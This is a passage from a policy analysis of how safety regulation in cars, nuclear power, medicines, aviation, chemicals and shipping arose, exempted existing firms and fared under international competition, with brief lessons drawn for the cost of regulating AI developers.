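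Thalidomide had already injured thousands of babies abroad, many born with severely shortened limbs. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it, but the American company had handed out more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 patients received them. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 later reported babies with deformities. Udall (1962) told his constituents in *Thalidomide* that distributing the drug this way was not illegal.

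The disaster did not help Kefauver's bill for eight months after the German withdrawal. Then in July 1962 he alerted the press to the danger, partly to revive the bill. On July 15 the *Washington Post* published Mintz's story about how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market, according to *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously the next month, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10. So the timing depended heavily on publicity that Kefauver had helped create.

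Kefauver still failed to win a provision meant to lower drug prices, according to a newspaper report from the time, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*.

The most expensive requirement in the new law, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the requirement wouldn't have protected anyone from it, and the 1938 law had already allowed Kelsey to block it. The new controls on human trials were much more relevant, since thousands of Americans had taken the unapproved drug. Hooper and Henderson argue in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024) that myths about the FDA's role have led the agency to obstruct beneficial drugs for decades. Peltzman's figures on the fall in new drugs give their argument some support. But many older drugs didn't work, so the requirement solved a real problem, though not the one that had alarmed the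 public.

Congress would probably have passed a weaker law within a few years even without the sulfanilamide deaths, but according to an FDA oral history, it would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide.

### Car safety and other rules without a disaster

No single crash led to the car safety law of 1966. About 36,000 people died on American roads in 1960 and about 47,000 in 1965, usually one or two at a time. In November 1965 Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologize at a Senate hearing. Congress passed the law that summer, and no one in either chamber voted against it on first passage. President Johnson signed it in September.

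Here too, reformers had already made progress. A House subcommittee had been holding hearings on car safety since 1956, and a 1964 law had led to safety standards for cars the government bought.

Carpenter and Sin mention Nader's work, along with Bhopal and thalidomide, as one of the critical events that scholars credit with new regulation. But if a book or a scandal counts as a crisis, the theory that crises lead to regulation is almost impossible to disprove, because most major laws follow one or the other. The stricter claim that costly rules need a sudden catastrophe is wrong for cars, whose safety standards eventually added about 6 percent to the price. Still, the harm was very visible, and most voters must have known someone who had been in a serious crash.

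Reactors are a harder case for the theory, because regulators had already tightened the rules sharply in the years before Three Mile Island. A 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama prompted some of these changes, but it killed nobody. Fear of a much larger accident, together with a new environmental law, led to most of the changes. Europe's REACH law on chemical testing didn't follow any one disaster either, although it cost the industry far less.

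### Disasters that led to little, or to the wrong rule

*Policy Shock* (2017), a comparative volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, finds that governments' responses range from tighter standards to cosmetic measures that disguise inaction. Wiener, one of its editors, also writes in *Recalibrating Risk* (2014) that some crises change little and that some rules arise without a crisis.

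Balleisen tentatively offers the Deepwater Horizon disaster as an example of a weak response. The oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed for 87 days. Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. The Interior Department reorganized its offshore regulator and, in 2016, tightened its rules for controlling wells, but the first Trump administration loosened them in 2019.

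The same disaster can also affect countries very differently. After Fukushima, France kept its reactors and upgraded them. Germany immediately shut its oldest ones and passed a law to close the rest by 2022, although none of them faced a comparable tsunami risk. Germany had first passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, and its government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had a complete policy ready to restore.

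Governments sometimes regulate the wrong thing, as Congress did with the 1,500-hour rule for pilots and the EPA did after the explosion in West, Texas. Such a rule can cost as much as a well-aimed one, so its cost may still be evidence of what an industry can bear. But once the public has lost interest, opponents can attack it more easily than a well-aimed rule.

Crises seem to make laws more demanding, at least in finance. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compares major financial laws that followed crises with others that didn't. It argues that more media coverage and congressional activity came before the crisis-driven laws, and that this gave legislators a reason to pass laws with a large impact. The comparison is useful because most accounts of famous disasters leave out laws passed without a crisis.

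### One event from each industry

The table gives one prominent event for each industry and an American law or rule that followed it.

| Industry | Event | Size of the harm | Delay to the law or rule | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Nader's book, 1965 | About 47,000 road deaths that year | 10 months | 60 years |
| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths | 17 months, for emergency planning | 46 years |
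| Medicines | Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | 8 months | 88 years |
| Aviation | TWA 800, 1996 | 230 deaths | 12 years, for fuel tanks | 18 years |
| Chemical plants | Bhopal, 1984 | More than 2,000 deaths, in India | 7 years, for OSHA's standard | 34 years |

All five are still in force, though Congress or regulators have amended most of them. Ryan notes this about the 1938 law in *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*.

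The number of deaths doesn't predict the length of the delay well. Bhopal killed far more people than the other single accidents, but it happened in another country, and OSHA issued its standard only after a plant in Texas had exploded too. Balleisen's list of factors includes both how close the public feels to a crisis and whether several happen in a row. A law that passes quickly can also take a long time to become expensive. Congress passed the car safety law ten months after Nader's book, but front air bags didn't become compulsory in all new cars until 31 years after the law passed.

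The table depends heavily on which events it includes. If the aviation row used the attacks of September 2001 and the rule on cockpit doors, the delay would be four months instead of 12 years. If the chemical row used the 2013 explosion in West, Texas, it would show a rule that the EPA mostly rescinded in less than three years. The events and rules are in the table because people remember them, which makes disasters look more effective and rules more durable than they are.

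To see how large this bias can be, suppose an economy has 100 serious industrial accidents, 20 of which lead to a costly rule, and governments issue another 10 costly rules without an accident. Two-thirds of the rules followed an accident, but only one accident in five led to a rule. Someone who looked only at the rules could therefore overestimate the chance that the next accident will produce one. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recalibrating risk* that there is an extensive literature on how disasters stimulate regulation. There is much less on disasters that regulators ignored, and nobody seems to have counted both kinds across all five industries.

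Governments can therefore adopt costly safety rules without a catastrophe, but nearly all the costs measured in these industries arose after people had seen serious harm or had come to fear it. Those costs may show what governments can sustain in those conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of what governments could impose on AI developers before people see or fear serious harm from AI. A forecast should give separate figures for a world with a visible AI disaster and a world without one, particularly since there might be no such warning with AI. The first figure could reasonably draw on the record for cars or medicines. For the second, the closest precedents are REACH, which cost very little, and the reactor rules of the 1970s, which cost a great deal but applied to a technology that the public already feared.

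## Checking who was exempted

Europe's REACH law is unusual in covering chemicals that were already on sale when it took effect. Most safety rules are less strict about what already exists. American car standards apply only to new cars, for example, and airlines can fly old jets that wouldn't meet the standards for a new design. Lawyers call it grandfathering when a rule exempts existing products, plants or firms but binds new ones. An industry can therefore appear to have absorbed a large cost that few of its members paid.

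### Why new products face stricter rules

The economist Robert Stavins calls such rules vintage-differentiated, because what a plant has to do depends on when it was built. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) gives several reasons why they are so common, including that it is often cheaper to install new equipment during construction than to retrofit it later, and that it seems unfair to change the rules for someone who has already built. A companion article, *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2006), covers the same subject.

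The other reasons are political. Owners of existing equipment can organize, as California drivers did in the 1960s when they defeated a requirement to retrofit their cars. People who will buy or build something in ten years don't know yet that they will, so they don't lobby.

Existing firms can profit from a strict rule. If a pollution limit makes every firm cut its output, prices rise, and the firms may earn more than before. The extra profit lasts only if competitors stay out, which gives existing firms a reason to support much tougher limits for newcomers.

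The lawyer Peter Huber made a broader argument in a 1983 law review article, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", and in a shorter essay, *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). In the essay, he argues that Congress uses two procedures. For old risks, an agency sets standards, but it has to find evidence of harm, and the company carries on as before until the agency acts. For new risks, an agency screens products through premarket approval, so the burden of proof is on the company.

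Uncertainty therefore counts against a new product but in favour of an old one. Screening can also keep a safe product off the market, such as a pesticide that would need $20 million of tests but earn its maker only $19 million. Regulators usually consider what the industry can afford when they set standards for old risks. OSHA thought a stricter cotton dust standard would cost too much, so the one the Supreme Court upheld in 1981 was expected to leave 15 percent of textile workers with lung disease.

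Huber thinks the main cause is that Congress overestimates how much cheaper it is to exclude a new risk than to reduce an old one, because factory owners and customers notice when a familiar product changes but don't miss one that never existed. This is plausible, though he doesn't test it against other explanations. His claim that new technologies are almost always safer than those they replace is too strong, given the serious harm caused by new drugs such as Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide.

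### How a strict rule can keep a dangerous plant open

Suppose a company has an old chemical plant that costs $50 million a year to run. A modern replacement would cost $44 million a year, including repayment of the construction loan, and would be much less likely to have a serious accident. The government then requires new plants to add safety equipment that costs another $10 million a year.

| Option | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a serious accident |
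|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plant | $50 million | 1 in 200 |
| Build a new plant without the rule | $44 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Build a new plant under the rule | $54 million | 1 in 2,000 |

Without the rule, the company would replace the old plant immediately. With the rule, the company saves $4 million a year by keeping the plant, and the neighbours face five times the risk they would have faced otherwise.

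The company won't keep the old plant forever, because old plants get more expensive to maintain. If the old plant's costs rise by $1 million a year, the company replaces it after four years, and the neighbours then get the safest option. But the four-year delay adds so much risk that the rule takes 36 years to prevent as many accidents as it caused. A rule that added only $5 million to the cost of a new plant wouldn't delay the replacement.

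### Evidence from clean-air rules

Most of the evidence on this effect concerns pollution. Stavins reports a 1982 study by Howard Gruenspecht of the stricter American emission standards for 1981 cars. Gruenspecht estimated that the standards reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years because some people kept their old, dirtier cars. As a result, carbon monoxide emissions over the first four years were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 percent below the level expected without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15 percent below. These figures come from a model of how drivers respond to prices, so they are less certain than direct measurements.

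Power plants last much longer than cars, so exempting existing ones can do more damage. The Clean Air Act's New Source Review program requires new power plants to install the best available pollution controls, but existing plants only have to do so if they make a major modification that increases emissions. One study that Stavins cites found that environmental regulation increased the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. It mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions, but an earlier study concluded that the delay in replacing old plants had harmed the environment. A third study found that utilities ran their new plants less because their sulphur-removal equipment was expensive to operate.

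The program can also discourage owners from improving an old plant, since an upgrade might count as a major modification and end the exemption.

So there is good evidence that these rules keep old equipment in use, but only mixed evidence that they increase total pollution. When they do, the increase usually lasts a few years. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on accidents in the same way.

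### The cost test for existing reactors

The NRC's backfit rule limits the changes it can demand at a reactor that already has a licence. *§ 50.109 Backfitting* (eCFR) requires the agency to show that a change would bring a "substantial increase" in protection and that this increase justifies the cost, including any lost output. The test doesn't apply to changes imposed before October 1985, so it came too late for most of the retrofits after Three Mile Island.

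The test does not apply when the NRC decides that a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. The agency must then require the change whatever it costs. It can also redefine what counts as adequate. Whether a measure has to pass the test therefore depends largely on whether the agency calls it necessary or an improvement.

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered existing reactors to prepare for large fires and explosions, which it considered necessary. Its rule *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) then required new reactors to be designed to withstand the impact of a large airliner, which it considered an improvement rather than a necessity. The agency exempted operating reactors from this rule. It also exempted plants that already had a construction permit, because redesigning a partly built plant could be an unwarranted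 financial burden.

That distinction later helped opponents of the new-reactor rule. In April 2026 the NRC set the rule to expire in April 2027 unless the agency extends it. An NRC official told Nuclear News (*NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, 2026) that the rule was never needed for adequate protection and no longer justified its cost, given how many companies now want to build reactors.

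After Fukushima, the cost test also decided a dispute over spent fuel, which American plants store in densely packed pools of water. Critics wanted utilities to move the older fuel into dry casks sooner. NRC staff calculated that the cancer risk from a pool accident was about 120 times lower than the agency's safety goal allowed, and that the costs of moving the fuel far exceeded the benefits. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* (2013). It noted that the staff's assumptions had favoured moving the fuel, since they assumed that emergency measures would fail at full pools but usually work at emptier ones.

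The commissioners voted four to one against further study. Lyman (2014), in *NRC Commissioners Kill Further Study of Moving Dangerously Radioactive Spent Fuel*, objected that the pools were dangerously overcrowded and vulnerable to terrorists as well as accidents. The calculation covered earthquakes in detail but is less convincing on terrorism, whose probability is much harder to estimate.

The protection may soon become stronger for plants under construction. Holland & Knight (2025) reports that President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to set stringent thresholds for requiring changes once construction has started. Such changes were expensive in the 1970s, so this could save a lot of money.

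### Old chemicals and old medicines

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted about 62,000 chemicals already in use from the review it required for new ones. The EPA could still restrict an old chemical, but it had to prove that the risk was unreasonable and choose the least burdensome way to reduce it. In 1989 it tried to ban most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer and had killed many thousands of workers. A court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. In the law's first 40 years, the agency restricted only five old chemicals or groups of chemicals.

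The requirements for new chemicals weren't heavy either. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before producing one, but it didn't have to run a standard set of safety tests.

Congress reformed the law in 2016 with support from both parties and much of the chemical industry, which wanted to avoid differing state rules. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost, although it still considers cost when it chooses a restriction. It also has to approve new chemicals before companies can make them. In 2024 it finally banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported. But the law requires only about 20 high-priority reviews at a time, and each takes around three years, so reviewing 1,000 old chemicals at that rate would take 150 years.

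Congress treated old medicines more strictly. The 1962 requirement to prove that drugs worked also covered those the FDA had approved since 1938. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to organize panels of experts, who began reviewing more than 3,000 products in 1966. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective.

Manufacturers fought some of these decisions. Upjohn went to court to keep selling Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics, after the panels found no good evidence that it worked better than one of them alone. Upjohn lost in 1970, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's power to withdraw drugs that lacked proper trials.

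The review shows that governments can apply an expensive standard to products already on sale. But the makers of old drugs had a large advantage over the makers of new ones, because they could keep selling them while the FDA examined their evidence, in some cases for 20 years. Most drugs from before 1938 escaped the review.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in December 1967. When Boeing finished the 737 MAX almost 50 years later, the agency approved it as an amendment to the same certificate. Under the FAA's changed-product rule, adopted in 2000, a significantly changed aircraft must meet current standards, except for parts the change doesn't affect and standards that would be impractical to meet or would add little to safety. In 2014 the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical to bring the 737's crew alerts fully up to date. Other modern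 Boeing airliners have a system that ranks warnings by urgency and helps pilots work out what has gone wrong.

Boeing had another reason to keep the aircraft similar. Airbus was selling a more efficient version of its A320, and Boeing wanted airlines that already flew 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without sending pilots to a simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if simulator training was required.

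The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it back down. A House committee's 2020 investigation found a 2013 Boeing meeting note containing a warning against describing MCAS as a new function, because that could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA staff responsible for training didn't know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time.

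On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX until it crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Governments grounded the aircraft worldwide. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and required pilots to train in a simulator.

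The grounding directly cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, not counting lost orders. In 2021 Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, though much of that was compensation for airlines that it had already counted. Boeing had about 5,000 orders for the MAX before the second crash, so giving every customer Southwest's discount would have cost it about $5 billion.

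A completely new certificate wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crashes. MCAS was new, and Boeing's main mistake was assuming that pilots would recognize a failure within seconds and correct it. But the exemption gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to make the aircraft seem unchanged, and the old alerting system gave the pilots several confusing warnings at once.

In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, starting in two years. Boeing hadn't finished certifying two versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. It warned that it might cancel the MAX 10, and argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same cockpit. In December 2022 Congress waived the deadline for both versions, over the objections of crash victims' families. In return, Boeing had to add another check on the angle-of-attack sensor readings and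 a way to silence false stall warnings, and airlines had to retrofit both to the MAX aircraft they already flew.

### Are exemptions a defect or the price of a rule?

Stavins thinks governments should eliminate rules that vary with the age of a plant or product, and he argued in The Environmental Forum (2005) that a strong supporter of environmental protection can agree. He prefers a cap on total pollution with tradable permits, so that an old plant pays for its emissions just as a new one does. Huber would instead have one agency compare each new product with the old one it would replace.

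The case for exemptions is that the alternative may be no rule. If Congress had required the makers of 62,000 chemicals to prove them safe in 1976, the bill would probably have failed. Retrofits can also be a poor use of money, especially for a plant that will close in a few years.

However, Congress has several times included existing firms. It extended the 1962 drug law to old products, and in 1990 it brought old power plants into a trading system for sulphur dioxide, mostly by giving their owners free permits. The permits covered part of the owners' costs but still rewarded them for cutting emissions, since they could sell any they didn't need. So an exemption may often be necessary to pass a rule, but lawmakers can end it later.

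### The cost to an industry and the cost to an entrant

Suppose an industry has 100 identical plants and replaces three a year. A rule adds 20 percent to the cost of running a new plant and exempts the old ones. After five years, 15 plants comply, so someone who divides the cost of the rule by the industry's total costs will put the burden at 3 percent. But a new company pays 20 percent more to run every plant it has, while competing with 85 plants that have no added costs.

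Exemptions matter more for some of the five industries than for others. The estimate of about 6 percent for cars needs little correction, because every carmaker's new models have to comply. American process safety rules for chemical plants also covered existing plants. Existing reactors, however, faced much smaller costs than new ones. Upgrades after Fukushima cost American owners about $40 per kilowatt, whereas even the lowest estimate of what earlier safety rules added to a new plant was $720, in 1982 dollars. In medicines, proving that drugs work costs perhaps 3 to 5 percent of the industry's sales, but a start-up without an approved drug has no sales to pay for its trials.

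The cost to a new entrant is a better guide to the alignment tax than the industry-wide average, because the alignment tax is also a cost of building something new. The average would be a good substitute only if the rule covered nearly everything the industry sold, and a rule that exempted existing AI models wouldn't cover that much at first.

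## Checking whether costs survive international competition

A company may escape a costly rule by moving to a country with laxer rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Some people therefore predict a "race to the bottom", in which strict countries lose factories and jobs until their governments weaken the rules. Others predict that companies will follow a large market's strict rules to keep selling there, and will often end up following them everywhere.

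### How strict rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel named the second pattern the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. In an interview broadcast by KBBI (2022), he explained that companies often find it easier to build everything to California's standards than to make a separate product for the rest of the country. Californians account for roughly one in eight consumer dollars spent in the United States. In the 1970s, German carmakers asked for stricter European emission rules. They already had to meet California's standards for the many cars they sold there, so a strict European rule would hurt their rivals more.

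The California effect needs a large, rich market with strict rules and foreign producers who already sell there. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. This correlation may not be causal, since countries able to build cars for rich markets may be better at regulating in general. But *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection that grew out of Vogel's book, reports that nearly all scholars who have examined the race to the bottom dispute it.

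The law professor Anu Bradford makes a similar argument about the European Union. Companies follow its rules abroad because of market pressure, without any treaty or threat of sanctions (Columbia Law School, *The Brussels Effect*). *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford 2012) sets out the conditions for this. The market must be large, and its government must have both the capacity to regulate and the will to be strict. The rule must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, because 450 million Europeans won't emigrate to buy cheaper goods, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere. It must also be impractical for the company to make a separate version for Europe.

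The last condition makes expensive safety rules less likely to spread abroad than cheap ones. Suppose a company sells a million heaters a year in Europe and a million elsewhere. Europe requires a $20 sensor, and making a separate version without it would cost $30 million a year. Adding the sensor to the other million heaters costs only $20 million, so the company puts it in all of them. If the sensor costs $40, the company makes two versions, and only European customers get the sensor.

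REACH, Europe's chemical testing law, has influenced other countries, although it cost too little to be good evidence about expensive rules. A foreign manufacturer can sell a substance in Europe only if an importer or a European representative registers it, so many foreign companies have had to produce the required data. South Korea passed a similar law in 2013, as did Turkey in 2017.

Britain kept a copy of REACH when it left the EU but lost access to the European database. Its government estimated that companies would have to spend around £2 billion to buy or recreate the data, and it has repeatedly postponed the deadlines for submitting it. Two countries with nearly identical rules can still make a company pay twice for safety data if neither accepts the other's evidence.

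### Shared standards and who enforces them

Drug companies had the same problem in the 1980s, when they often had to repeat trials for each market. In 1990 regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines on how to run trials and present the results.

The ICH can't punish anyone, but regulators can reject a drug if its trials don't meet the guidelines. After French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences in India had manipulated heart recordings in studies of generic drugs, European regulators recommended in 2015 that countries suspend about 700 products. European regulators could act on studies done in Hyderabad because the companies that relied on them wanted to sell in Europe.

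The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards and since 1999 has audited how well governments supervise safety, but it can't ground an airline. The United States has more leverage because its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates countries whose airlines fly to the US. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight and in Category 2 if it doesn't.

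Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually continue their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported when the FAA downgraded Costa Rica. According to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*, the freeze now begins as soon as the FAA tells a country's regulator about its concerns. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, American airlines could add routes between the two countries but Mexican airlines couldn't. Mexico reformed its aviation law to regain the higher rating.

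The threat works only on countries whose airlines want to expand in the United States. The FAA also downgraded Russia in 2022, which blocked new service and partnerships, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*. But the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine, so the downgrade could do little further harm to Russian airlines.

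Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, when an authority in one member country tests and approves a vehicle or part, every other member that applies the same regulation has to accept the approval. Germany, for example, accepts a headlamp that Japan has approved. In most of these countries an owner can't register a new car without such approvals.

The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations, because it relies on self-certification. In 1998 it joined a weaker agreement, which produces common technical rules but doesn't oblige countries to accept foreign approvals. A carmaker selling a model in both the United States and Europe still has to satisfy both systems.

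In a joint statement of August 21, 2025, the EU and the United States said they intended to accept each other's car standards. The EU exported about 670,000 new vehicles to the United States that year, worth €31 billion, according to WAM's *ACEA calls for swift conclusion of US trade deal* (2026). So far, though, the two sides have mostly dealt with tariffs. *EU Council, European Parliament reach deal on US trade pact* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened much higher tariffs on European goods, including cars, if the EU didn't carry out its commitments by July 4, 2026.

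On May 20 the European Parliament and member states agreed on two regulations that remove European tariffs on American industrial goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU executive applauds implementation progress on US trade deal*. The EU and the US had also agreed to keep working on non-tariff barriers, including differences in car standards, according to Insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. Neither side appears to have begun accepting cars built only to the other's standards.

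If the EU and the United States accept each other's car safety standards, a carmaker could choose whichever is cheaper to meet. European rules require tests of how badly the front of a car would injure a pedestrian, and American rules don't. Accepting American cars could therefore weaken European protection without anyone repealing a rule. But Carol Flannagan and colleagues' *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and U.S. Vehicles* (2015) found that cars built to American standards protected people better in rollovers, while European ones did better in frontal and side crashes.

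Nuclear safety has the weakest enforcement of the four. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, governments report on their reactors every three years and review each other's reports, but a country faces no penalty for a bad review. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade existing reactors towards the standards for new ones. The United States and several others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

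The EU got much further by controlling access to something other countries wanted. Before it admitted Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, it made them agree to close eight Soviet-designed reactors, including two that supplied most of Lithuania's electricity. It also helped pay for the closures.

### Shipping as a test of arbitrage

Shipping should be the easiest industry in which to escape safety rules. A ship must follow the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can change the flag without moving a factory or losing a customer. Some countries, including Panama and Liberia, register foreign-owned ships for a fee. Critics call these registries "flags of convenience", while the countries prefer "open registries".

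Using a broad definition, Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, calculated that flags of convenience covered 42 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity in 1980 and 75 percent in 2019. For container ships, the share rose from 20 to 82 percent. To test whether owners were trying to cut costs, Vuillemey examined 1,715 large ships and found that owners were more likely to adopt such a flag when freight rates were low. They also seemed more likely to do so after losing another ship at sea, but that result was barely significant and disappeared under the broad definition. Owners also change flags to get lower taxes and cheaper crews, so lax safety rules explain only part of the trend.

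Governments found another way to enforce the rules despite this apparent race to the bottom. A ship has to enter ports to earn money, and a port's government can inspect it whatever flag it flies. If inspectors find serious defects, they can detain the ship until the owner fixes them. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU).

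The agreement's members use three years of results to rank each flag with at least 30 inspections on a white, grey or black list, according to the Paris MoU's *2025 Performance lists* (2026). The table uses figures for 2023–2025 from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
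| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, and the Marshall Islands' rate is close to Britain's. But Panama's rate is more than four times Norway's, and ships from some small registries are far worse. Inspectors also choose riskier ships more often, so these rates don't measure the share of each fleet that is unsafe.

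The evidence on accidents also suggests that the gap has narrowed. *Flag states and safety* (2002) examined 3,194 accidents from 1997 to 1999 and found that flags of convenience, especially newer ones, had a worse record than other flags. *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry* (Knapp, 2020) found that traditional flags were among those with the highest expected accident costs per ton of shipping. That measure also depends on the value of the ships and their cargo, so it doesn't prove that open registries had become safer than traditional ones. The International Chamber of Shipping says the distinction no longer indicates quality, but it represents shipowners, many of whom use open registries.

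Inspections probably helped. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff's *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* found that reported defects fell by 63 percent from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since a ship in unusually bad condition tends to look better the next time. Knapp compared accident risks with and without an inspection, adjusting for characteristics such as a ship's age and size, and estimated that inspections avert costs equal to 25 to 40 percent of the $14 billion to $18 billion at risk each year.

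The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre describes the result as a race to the middle. Open registries raised their standards to keep their ships welcome in port, while traditional maritime countries created second registries with somewhat looser rules. DeSombre credits trade unions as well as governments, because unions took action against ships that didn't meet international labour standards.

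Port inspections are much less effective against ships that can avoid strict ports. Since 2022, a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers has carried oil from Russia and other countries under sanctions. The insurer Allianz has estimated its size at about 600 ships, roughly 17 percent of the world's tankers. These ships load and unload in friendly countries or transfer oil at sea, and some sail under forged registrations. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that such fraud is growing and that the share of inspections leading to detention rose from 3.81 percent in 2023 to 4.18 percent in 2025. Inspectors also banned ships from the region's ports 19 times in 2025, according to the Paris MoU (2026).

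### What moves abroad, and why

A country with strict rules can enforce them on foreign ships that visit its ports, but it has much less control over a factory that moves abroad. It is hard to measure how often strict rules drive factories abroad, because poor countries usually have both lower wages and laxer rules, and a company that moves to one may only want the cheaper labour.

Studies that compare industries facing different increases in regulation can partly separate the two. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Imports rose most, relative to exports, in industries whose pollution control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the change due to regulation equaled 10 percent of the total growth in trade.

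Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found that the Clean Air Act caused regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The most heavily regulated firms didn't favour developing countries, so cheap labour is unlikely to explain the increase. Both studies are about pollution, and chemical companies spend far more on controlling pollution than on preventing accidents, so the effect of accident rules alone is probably smaller.

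The effect can still be large in a single dangerous industry. In 2009 the United States made its limit on lead in the air ten times stricter, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022) that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply. Mexican wages had been low for decades, so they can't explain the timing of the rise. Babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants became less healthy compared with those born slightly farther away.

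Shipbreaking has both attractions. Yards in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan took apart nearly 90 percent of the tonnage scrapped in 2019, usually on open beaches, where workers die every year and toxic waste washes into the sea. Since the end of 2018 the EU has required ships with European flags to use approved yards, but an owner can sell a ship to a middleman who changes the flag. Vuillemey found that 55 percent of ships scrapped in 2019 had a new flag for their last voyage, a practice that hardly existed in the early 2000s.

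Clinical trials have moved for different reasons. Of 509 phase 3 trials run by the 20 largest American drug companies, 157 took place entirely outside the United States, according to Seth Glickman and colleagues' *Ethical and Scientific Implications of the Globalization of Clinical Research* (2009). A leading Indian hospital charged less than a tenth as much per patient record as a second-tier American hospital. Faster patient recruitment also drew companies abroad.

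Local rules matter too. India tightened its rules in 2013, including those on compensation for injured patients, and approvals of new trials fell from roughly 260 in 2012 to about 100 in 2013. Wages didn't change nearly fast enough to explain that drop, though slower decisions by the regulator caused some of it.

But a company that saves on labour by moving a trial abroad still has to prove to the FDA that the drug works before selling it in America. The FDA supervises foreign trials less closely, however. In 2008 it inspected 0.7 percent of foreign trial sites, compared with 1.9 percent of American ones, according to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services.

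The same distinction explains why rules for ships in service held up better than rules for scrapping them, since only a working ship has to return to port. Governments have been able to enforce safety costs across borders mainly when a physical product or vehicle had to enter their market and an official could refuse it. Even then, companies comply only as long as market access is worth more to them than the safety measures cost. Refusing entry may be much harder with an AI service delivered over the internet.

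## Checking who paid and what kept firms complying

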